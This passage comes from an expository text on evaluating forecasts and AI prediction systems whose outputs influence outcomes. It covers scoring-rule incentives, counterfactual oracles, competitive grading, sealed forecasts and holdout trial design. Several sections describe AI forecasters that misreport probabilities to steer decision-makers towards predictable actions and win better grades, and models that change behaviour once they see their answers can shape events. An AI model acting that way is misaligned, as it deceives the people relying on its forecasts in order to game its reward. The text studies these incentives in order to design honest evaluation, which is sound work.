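Traders earn points for improving the market's forecasts. An honest trader would lower the forecast for solar to 33%. The company would then choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing because the forecast for wind was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar. The trader can then expect to earn about 0.22 points for correcting the solar forecast, and nobody tests the false claim about wind. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a single expert faces a similar temptation.

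Boeken and colleagues turn this into a general impossibility result. Let $\bar{S}(F, P)$ be the expected grade of a forecast $F$ when outcomes follow the distribution $P$, with higher grades better. Suppose there are two distributions, $P_0$ and $P_1$, and a wrong forecast $\tilde{F} \neq P_1$ such that

$$\bar{S}(P_0, P_0) < \bar{S}(\tilde{F}, P_1) < \bar{S}(P_1, P_1).$$

A scoring rule cannot guarantee honest forecasts for every way a decision-maker might respond if it gives a better score to a slightly wrong forecast of something easy to predict than to a perfect forecast of something hard to predict. This is true even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision-maker's action.

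The Brier score meets this condition. With its sign reversed so that higher is better, a perfect forecast of an event with a 50% chance has an expected score of −0.25. For an event with a 10% chance, a perfect forecast has an expected score of −0.09, and a forecast of 20% has −0.10. If a decision-maker takes the action with the 50% event when the forecasts are correct or nearly so, and the action with the 10% event otherwise, the forecaster can expect −0.10 by wrongly forecasting 20% for the second action, which is better than the −0.25 it would get for correct forecasts. The result applies to scoring rules that use only the outcome and the forecast for the chosen action, so any remedy has to use more information or restrict how the decision-maker responds.

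### Taking some actions at random

Chen and colleagues restore traders' incentive to forecast honestly in decision markets by giving every action some chance of being chosen. The market divides the trader's payment by the probability with which the action was chosen. This is inverse probability weighting again, and it makes the expected payment the same as if the company had tested both investments.

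In the solar and wind example, an honest trader now earns an expected 0.22 points for correcting solar and nothing for wind. A trader who lies about wind loses an expected 0.32 points on that claim, for an overall loss of about 0.10. This is true whether the company takes the less promising action 10% or 1% of the time.

This honesty requires the company to sometimes make what it thinks is the worse investment. A health ministry would sometimes have to decide about distancing at random. Lowering the chance of choosing the worse option to 1% makes bad decisions rarer, but the market must then multiply some payments by 100. Hudson adds that people may be unable to commit to a sufficiently bad action, or to state the exact probability of each choice.

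Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert for a recommendation and paying the expert according to the result. The decision-maker doesn't have to choose randomly, but must be able to say how much each outcome is worth. A good recommendation is poor evidence of forecasting skill, since an expert can choose the better investment while being badly wrong about both probabilities.

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability from the grade. Suppose a forecaster gives $n$ comparable cases the same probability $F$, they all get the same response, and the event happens in a share $\hat{p}$ of them. Then

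$$(\hat{p} - F)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}$$

is, on average, equal to the squared error $(F-q)^2$, so pushing events towards certainty earns nothing by itself. The method could work for forecasts about a hundred similar towns, but it needs at least two cases, and a national election provides one. It also rewards correctness after publication, not skill. In the bank example, all three correct forecasts would get a perfect expected grade, although they lead to very different risks of a run.

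### Grading only the hidden answers

Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* is an AI system that earns a grade only when a random device keeps its answer from all readers. Suppose this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $m_0$ be the chance of the event when nobody reads the answer. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

$$\varepsilon\big[(F - m_0)^2 + m_0(1 - m_0)\big].$$

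The system cannot change $m_0$, the risk when its forecast is withheld, because nobody sees the forecast in the cases that are scored. Its best forecast is therefore $F = m_0$, so this remedy rewards skill directly.

One drawback is a small sample. A system that answers 400 questions a year and hides 5% of its answers gets about 20 grades. The published answers are also easy to misread. In the epidemic example, the best answer is that an outbreak is certain, but this assumes that nobody reads the forecast. Officials do read it, impose distancing and prevent the outbreak, so the public may think the forecast failed.

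Similar forecasts from other AI systems could also undermine the method. Suppose several systems forecast the failure of a bank that would otherwise survive. The experimenter hides one system's forecast, but the others are published and cause a run on the bank. The hidden forecast then looks accurate, even though the bank failed because of the published ones. To find out what would have happened without AI forecasts, the experimenter would have to hide all of them.

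### Grading forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy uses at least two forecasters. Each one's grade is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals:

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j.$$

If one forecaster pushes the decision-maker towards an easily predicted action, everyone's accuracy improves and the gain cancels out.

Suppose two AI systems both believe that solar has a 33% chance of a profit and wind a 40% chance. Solar's outcome is slightly easier to predict because its chance is further from 50%. A single system graded by the Brier score might therefore forecast 0% for wind so that the company chooses solar. With two systems, the company can use the more favourable forecast for each investment. If one system forecasts 0% for wind and the other 40%, the company chooses wind. Their expected Brier scores are then 0.40 and 0.24, so the first system loses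 to the second by 0.16. If both forecast 0%, either could gain by switching to its honest forecast of 40%.

Hudson proves that this kind of competition leads the decision-maker to the best action, and that no other form of scoring can do this without building in preferences between outcomes. In simulations with eight actions, models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, because they steered users towards predictable choices. Models trained to compete improved on both measures, and their users made better decisions.

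The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Forecasters also have little incentive to be exactly right about actions that nobody takes. The joint grade does not measure skill, because in equilibrium every forecaster's expected grade is zero, whether they all know a great deal or very little. An evaluator could use the joint grade to encourage honest forecasts, but would still have to compare those forecasts with withheld outcomes to measure skill.

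### Questions the forecast cannot influence

An evaluator can also choose questions or publication dates so that the forecast can't affect the outcome. A *sealed forecast* stays secret until the outcome is known. The forecaster can deposit it with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the forecast but lets anyone check later that nobody altered it. A developer could seal a thousand forecasts and open only the best hundred, so the evaluator should register the questions in advance and open every forecast.

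A sealed election forecast can't help anyone prepare for the result, but it can be tested against what happens when it is withheld. Voters still see polls, market prices and other forecasts as usual. Like a hidden oracle answer, a sealed forecast can therefore look accurate because similar public forecasts influenced the event.

People have little time to respond to a forecast with a very short horizon. Boeken and colleagues cite Covid forecasters who chose horizons so short that new public health measures would hardly affect the result. Many of the people who will enter hospital next week are already infected, so a policy announced today cannot prevent most of those admissions. But accuracy one week ahead is weak evidence of accuracy three months ahead, when behaviour and policy have had time to change. Shortening the horizon also helps less in financial markets, where traders can react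 within seconds.

The cleanest questions are about outcomes that are already settled but that the forecaster cannot know. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked AI models to predict the results of economic studies, nearly all of them randomized trials. The models saw the researchers' published plans but had no access to the web, and the results became public only after the models' training data ended. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

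Vivalt tested the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The errors below are in standard deviations, which make effects on income, test scores and other outcomes comparable.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect in any study | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's squared error was about 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect, and about 39% lower than the error from predicting the other papers' average. Astra made its forecasts after the trials had ended, so influence on the results cannot explain its lower error.

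Leakage could explain the advantage if a model had seen the results in training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasting, treats tests on already-resolved questions as inconclusive partly for this reason. Vivalt searched for earlier public reports of each study's findings and excluded papers that had them. The models could also flag any results they remembered, and they flagged some in the excluded papers but none in the rest. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because a few papers with large errors account for much of the average. Most of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt drew from the plans had no clear match in the published results, and the matched questions may be easier or harder than the others.

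This is strong evidence that AI models can predict things they have not seen, but their skill may not carry over to influential public questions. A trial's plan specifies the treatment, the participants and the outcome, and Vivalt found that models forecast more accurately from longer plans, but nobody writes such a plan for a banking crisis. A trial result is also an average over many participants, whereas an election or crisis may depend on a few decisions by people trying to outguess one another.

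Publishing a correct forecast of a bank run also requires knowing how depositors will react to the forecast. A test on finished trials does not measure that ability. It also cannot detect a system that gives misleading forecasts when it can gain by influencing the outcome, because the system has nothing to gain in a finished trial. Hudson warns that a model trained entirely on historical questions might behave differently once it recognises that its answers can change events.

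## Planning a test of skill: design, sample size and cost

A lender or hospital usually needs to test a system whose scores already affect outcomes, or soon will. The evaluator has to plan most of the test before staff see the first score, because nobody can later observe what would have happened without the score. The preparation has five steps.

1. Save each score as soon as the system produces it, before anyone can see it, along with the time, the inputs and the model's version. An update can move people across a cut-off, so the version matters. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a regression discontinuity for models that keep learning, which an analyst can't use without knowing what score each patient had at the time.
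2. Record who saw the score and what they did. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the use of a model from the clinician's decision, the treatment the patient gets and the outcome, since a clinician may overrule the model and a planned treatment may not happen. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers. Without a record of their decisions, an evaluator might have blamed the tool's advice for the lack of effect.
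3. Name the reference forecast. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent run in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while the existing process continued to decide who got rental assistance. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. To judge the model's skill, an evaluator would compare this with a list of the same length from a simple rule, such as choosing people who had used those services before.
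4. Fix the outcome, the length of follow-up and the main measure of accuracy. Staff should measure the outcome in the same way whether or not they saw the score. The accuracy measure should suit the decision. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated a sepsis warning system in which a model with an AUC of 0.806 did up to 22.8% better at getting care to patients who needed it than one with an AUC of 0.826. The AUC gives equal weight to every cut-off, including those the hospital would never use.
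5. Choose the strongest feasible design from the table below.

| Design | What it identifies | For which cases | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized disclosure by case | Skill and disclosure effect | All cases in the trial | One case's disclosure does not affect another's outcome |
| Randomized disclosure by site or decision-maker | Skill and disclosure effect | All cases in the trial | Sites or decision-makers do not affect one another |
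| Randomized disclosure near a cut-off | Skill and disclosure effect | Cases near the cut-off | Same as for randomization by case |
| Staged roll-out | Skill and disclosure effect | Cases at sites that join at different times | Sites would otherwise have changed equally |
| Silent run | Skill | All cases before launch | Staff work as usual, and later cases are similar |
| Outage that hides scores | Skill, and the disclosure effect if similar disclosed cases exist | Cases decided during the outage | The outage is unrelated to risk and affects only the score |
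| New version run alongside the old one | Effect of a changed label, and skill the new version adds | Cases with a changed label | Nothing else changes for those cases alone |
| Regression discontinuity | Effect of one label compared with another | Cases at the cut-off | Risk under each label changes smoothly at the cut-off |
| Live log with statistical correction | Skill | Cases similar to some that got each treatment | Records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome |
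| Live log alone | Deployed accuracy only | Cases with recorded outcomes | None |
| Sealed forecast | Skill | Public events | Similar public forecasts do not influence the event |

If the system has not launched and the organisation only wants to measure its skill, a silent run is usually the best choice. No one loses access to forecasts they already had, and every case counts towards the test. A randomized trial is worth the extra effort when the organisation also wants to measure the effect of disclosing forecasts, or when the system is already in use.

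### How many cases a test needs

In this invented example, a lender gives a low score to half its borrowers and a high score to the other half, and randomly hides some of the scores from its loan officers.

| Score | Default rate, score withheld | Default rate, score disclosed | Disclosure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 10% | −6 points |
| High | 24% | 30% | +6 points |
| Gap between high and low | 8 points | 20 points | +12 points |

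Of the 20-point gap in the lender's ordinary records, 8 points are skill and 12 are disclosure effect. The number of withheld cases needed at each score to detect a gap between default rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of the assumed size. For withheld rates of 16% and 24%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3168 / 0.0064, or about 390 withheld borrowers with each score. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample, so with rates of 18% and 22%, a gap of 4 points, the lender would need about 1,560 with each score.

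These sample sizes are enough to detect skill but not to measure it precisely. With 390 borrowers at each score and an observed gap of 8 points, the 95% interval would run from about 2.4 to 13.6 points. Narrowing it to 2 points on either side would take about 3,040 borrowers at each score.

The disclosure effect needs a separate sample-size calculation. Detecting the 12-point difference between the two gaps takes about 340 borrowers in each of the four combinations of score and disclosure. Detecting the 6-point effect on high-score borrowers alone takes about 850 high-score borrowers in each group, one with the score disclosed and one with it withheld.

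The 8-point gap shows that the scores sort borrowers by risk, but not that the probabilities attached to them are right. If the low score meant a 10% chance of default and the high score 30%, the skill score on withheld outcomes would be about −1%, slightly worse than giving everyone the 20% base rate. Changing the two probabilities to 16% and 24% would raise it to +1%. An evaluator should report the default rate at each score as well as the gap.

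### Hiding some scores while showing others

The calculation assumes that hiding one borrower's score does not affect other borrowers, and that officers treat the borrower as they would if scores did not exist. But an officer who takes a missing score as a bad sign may charge more, which would make the default rate among borrowers with hidden scores too high. Telling officers that a lottery chose which scores to hide should reduce this suspicion. Even then, if rival lenders can see the same scores, they may attract the borrowers who look safe and leave this lender with a riskier group. To learn what would happen if no lender had the scores, the evaluator would have to hide them from every lender in an area.

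Limited capacity creates a similar problem in hospitals and public services. Chan and colleagues give an example with 100 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of asking for a service, or 60% if an algorithm flags them. Suppose there are 10 places, allocated at random when too many people ask. Without flags, about 10 people ask, so there are enough places on average. If the evaluator hides the scores of half the people (the holdout) and the algorithm flags the top 40% of the other half, about 20 people ask. Someone in the holdout who asks then has only about an even chance of getting a place. Outcomes in the holdout are therefore worse than they would be without any scores, which makes the algorithm look more helpful than it is.

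When the same decision-maker handles cases with and without scores, the share of cases with scores can also affect how they decide each one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) considers judges who pay more attention to a score the more often they see one. Suppose always following a formula would raise a judge's rate of requiring bail by 20 percentage points. If the judge follows it in 50% of disagreements when half the cases have scores, and in 70% when all do, a trial that shows half the scores would find a 10-point rise, but full use would cause a 14-point rise. Judges with limited capacity may instead stop responding to high-risk warnings when they see too many, so the same trial would exaggerate the effect of showing every score.

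The Dane County researchers found no sign that scores in earlier cases affected later decisions. Raji and Liu reply that the researchers' statistical test could not have detected such an effect. The test reshuffles the order of cases but keeps the proportion with scores at one half, and in Raji and Liu's model the effect depends on that proportion.

In Raji and Liu's mathematical models, judges who see no score for a case decide it as they always did, so the holdout still gives the correct outcomes when scores are withheld, even though the estimated disclosure effect is wrong. Skill is harder to measure if judges learn patterns from the scores they see and apply them to cases without scores. Raji and Liu mention this possibility but mostly don't model it.

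Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial that can detect such learning. Some decision-makers always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it changed how people decide without it. If it did not, hidden cases from an ordinary trial are a reasonable guide to withheld outcomes. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool.

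### Randomizing by hospital, region or period

One way to limit interference is to randomize larger units. A lender could hide every score at some branches and none at others. Borrowers at the same branch tend to have similar outcomes because they share a local economy and the same loan officers, so each additional borrower at a branch adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by

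$$1 + (b - 1)\rho,$$

where $b$ is the number of borrowers studied at each branch and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between branches. If $b$ is 50 and $\rho$ is 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. Detecting the 6-point effect on high-score borrowers would then take about 1,690 of them in each arm instead of 850, which means 34 branches with scores and 34 without.

The test of skill loses much less precision because it compares high-score and low-score borrowers at the same branches. A local recession that raises default equally in both groups cancels out. About 390 borrowers at each score would still be enough unless the gap in default rates between the two groups varies a lot from branch to branch.

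Assigning the scores by region prevents more interference than assigning them by branch, but there are fewer regions than branches. If three of six regions use the scores, there are only 20 possible assignments. Even if every region with scores did worse than every region without them, a two-sided test based on those assignments could not give a p-value below 10%. The regions without scores would still provide evidence of skill from thousands of individual borrowers.

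An organisation with only one site can randomize periods, for example by hiding all scores in randomly chosen months. This suits loans, where the officer sets the price once. It works poorly for patients whose stay spans months with and without scores. Staff may also remember what they learned in the previous month.

Randomizing by decision-maker avoids mixing hidden and visible scores. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of people who learn to rely on a tool, their design removed the bias of randomizing case by case but made estimates less precise. When full exposure raised agreement with the tool by 20 percentage points, their design had lower overall error than randomizing by case with about 175 or more decision-makers. When exposure raised agreement by only 5 points, it needed about 3,700, more than most organisations have. A small organisation that expects little learning may therefore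 do better to randomize cases and accept some bias.

Economists often use a two-level design to measure interference directly. A lender could hide 10% of scores at some branches, half at others and all at the rest. If borrowers with the same hidden score default equally often at all three kinds of branch, interference is probably small, and later tests can use the cheaper case-by-case design.

### Withholding a possibly useful warning

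A patient in a holdout still receives usual care but may miss a warning that would have helped. Before a trial, it may be unclear whether the warning helps. In the lending illustration, with 390 low-score and 390 high-score borrowers, hiding the score causes about 23 more defaults among the low-score borrowers and prevents about 23 among the high-score ones.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that not using a holdout can be less ethical than using one. A risk score becomes inaccurate as the population changes, and retraining it on patients it has already helped can make it worse. Without a holdout, every later patient is left with a less accurate score. They accept that a holdout can't be used where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, and think it easier to justify for less serious conditions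 such as tooth decay. Their argument supports a small holdout better than a large one, since the people who go without the score do not benefit from the next version. It is weak where a trial has already shown that the score's warnings save lives.

**Randomizing only near the cut-off.** A hospital can always show its most urgent warnings and draw lots only among borderline patients. This is a *tie-breaker design*. Some programmes need such a lottery anyway because they run out of places among people with similar scores. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculate its precision when scores are evenly spread, half of the people get the treatment and outcomes follow straight lines. If the lottery covers the middle fraction $\Delta$ of people, one observation is worth

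$$1 + 3\Delta^2(2 - \Delta^2)$$

observations in a regression discontinuity. A lottery for everyone is worth 4, and one for the middle half is worth about 2.3. If the benefit of treatment rises steadily with the score, randomizing the middle half gives up a quarter of what targeting gains over choosing at random. Precision need not always come at the expense of benefit. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that some designs in which a higher score never lowers the chance of treatment can beat a lottery for everyone on both.

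These figures describe how well the design measures the effect of a treatment or label. The design is less suited to measuring skill because it covers a narrow range of scores. Halving the range may also halve the gap in withheld risk between its upper and lower parts. In the lending illustration, that would turn the 8-point test into the 4-point one, which needs four times the sample. The test also leaves out the highest-risk patients, for whom an accurate forecast may matter most.

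**Short delays.** A hospital could show randomly chosen readmission scores two days late. Readmissions during those two days count as outcomes with the forecast withheld, but later ones do not. The method suits outcomes that happen quickly, though delaying forecasts of them may be dangerous, as a two-day delay to a sepsis warning would be.

If a hospital group can't train all its staff at once, it can stage the roll-out and randomize the order in which its sites join. This need not deny anyone a warning they would otherwise have had. But once the last site joins, there are no more cases in which the forecast is withheld, so the group has no comparison cases for testing the next version.

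**Small added noise.** The system shows everyone a score with a small random amount added. Like other tests that vary the displayed score, this one provides no outcomes for people whose score was withheld. It also needs a large sample. In the lending illustration, raising the displayed score from 10% to 30% changes the disclosure effect by 12 percentage points, or 0.6 points for each point of score. If the effect is linear and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting it would take about 8,700 borrowers.

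**Stopping rules.** A trial can end early if patients in one group do clearly worse. The researchers have to set the rule in advance, because looking at the results five times with an ordinary 5% test raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Stopping early because a tool seems to help tends to exaggerate the benefit, and may leave too few withheld outcomes to measure skill. The researchers could then continue with a lottery near the cut-off if the evidence of benefit comes mainly from higher-risk patients.

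### A holdout for retraining

Retraining a model on outcomes that its own scores helped prevent can undo its benefit, as happened with Boeken and colleagues' simulated alarm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues look for a way to avoid this when predicting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. A score called ASPRE helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Retraining it only on women who were scored but took no aspirin would not solve the problem, because the score helped decide who was in that group.

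They propose randomly choosing some women to receive usual care without a score, then training the next version on their outcomes. A larger holdout makes the new version more accurate but leaves more women without a score in the meantime. With $N$ women, $n$ of them in the holdout, the total cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)(N - n).$$

Here $k_1$ is the expected cost for a woman without a score, and $k_2(n)$ is the expected cost for a woman whose score comes from a model trained on $n$ cases. As $n$ grows, $k_2(n)$ falls, but by less and less.

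For a population with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout was 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. The expected totals were 8,172 and 8,164 cases of pre-eclampsia, so the exact size hardly mattered. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a slightly larger holdout, because expected cases can rise much faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large. They did not have the original patient records, so their estimate depends on simulated data for how quickly the model improves. Under common assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a country with four times as many pregnancies would need a holdout only twice as large.

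The same holdout can test the current model, which was never trained on these women's data. The new version must also be tested on cases it wasn't trained on, so the developer can divide the holdout into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served as the test.

Retraining needs recent cases, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would recruit the holdout shortly before each update. A small permanent holdout spreads the cases over time and can also reveal a decline between updates. A lender that makes 20,000 loans a year and hides 4% of its scores would have 800 withheld cases a year, enough to check for an 8-point gap annually. Checking for a 4-point gap would take about four years of pooled cases, and the borrowers or the economy may change in that time.

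Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether accuracy has dropped by more than a set margin. The test makes more sense with such a holdout, because preventing outcomes outside it would not trigger the warning. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a readmission model that suddenly became less accurate. Monitoring live outcomes without correction was the fastest way to detect some changes and among the slowest for others. Randomizing follow-up appointments sped up detection when risk had changed for patients who got one. It slowed detection when risk had changed for the larger group who usually did not, because randomization gave some of them appointments.

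A retrained model may also need a new test of its disclosure effect. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses data from trials of earlier models to bound the effect of a new one. It assumes that a correct prediction leads to outcomes no worse than an incorrect one would. This is plausible for a single case, but it could fail if a new model gives so many more alerts that tired staff ignore even the correct ones.

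Companies that make products with language models can lose outcome data in the same way. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that lets automated evaluations decide which changes to release, without a live experiment on each. The company then no longer learns whether the approved changes help users. If high evaluation scores stop leading to better results, the remaining experiments may show nothing unusual. The paper recommends testing a random share of the approved changes, and if necessary some rejected ones, in live experiments.
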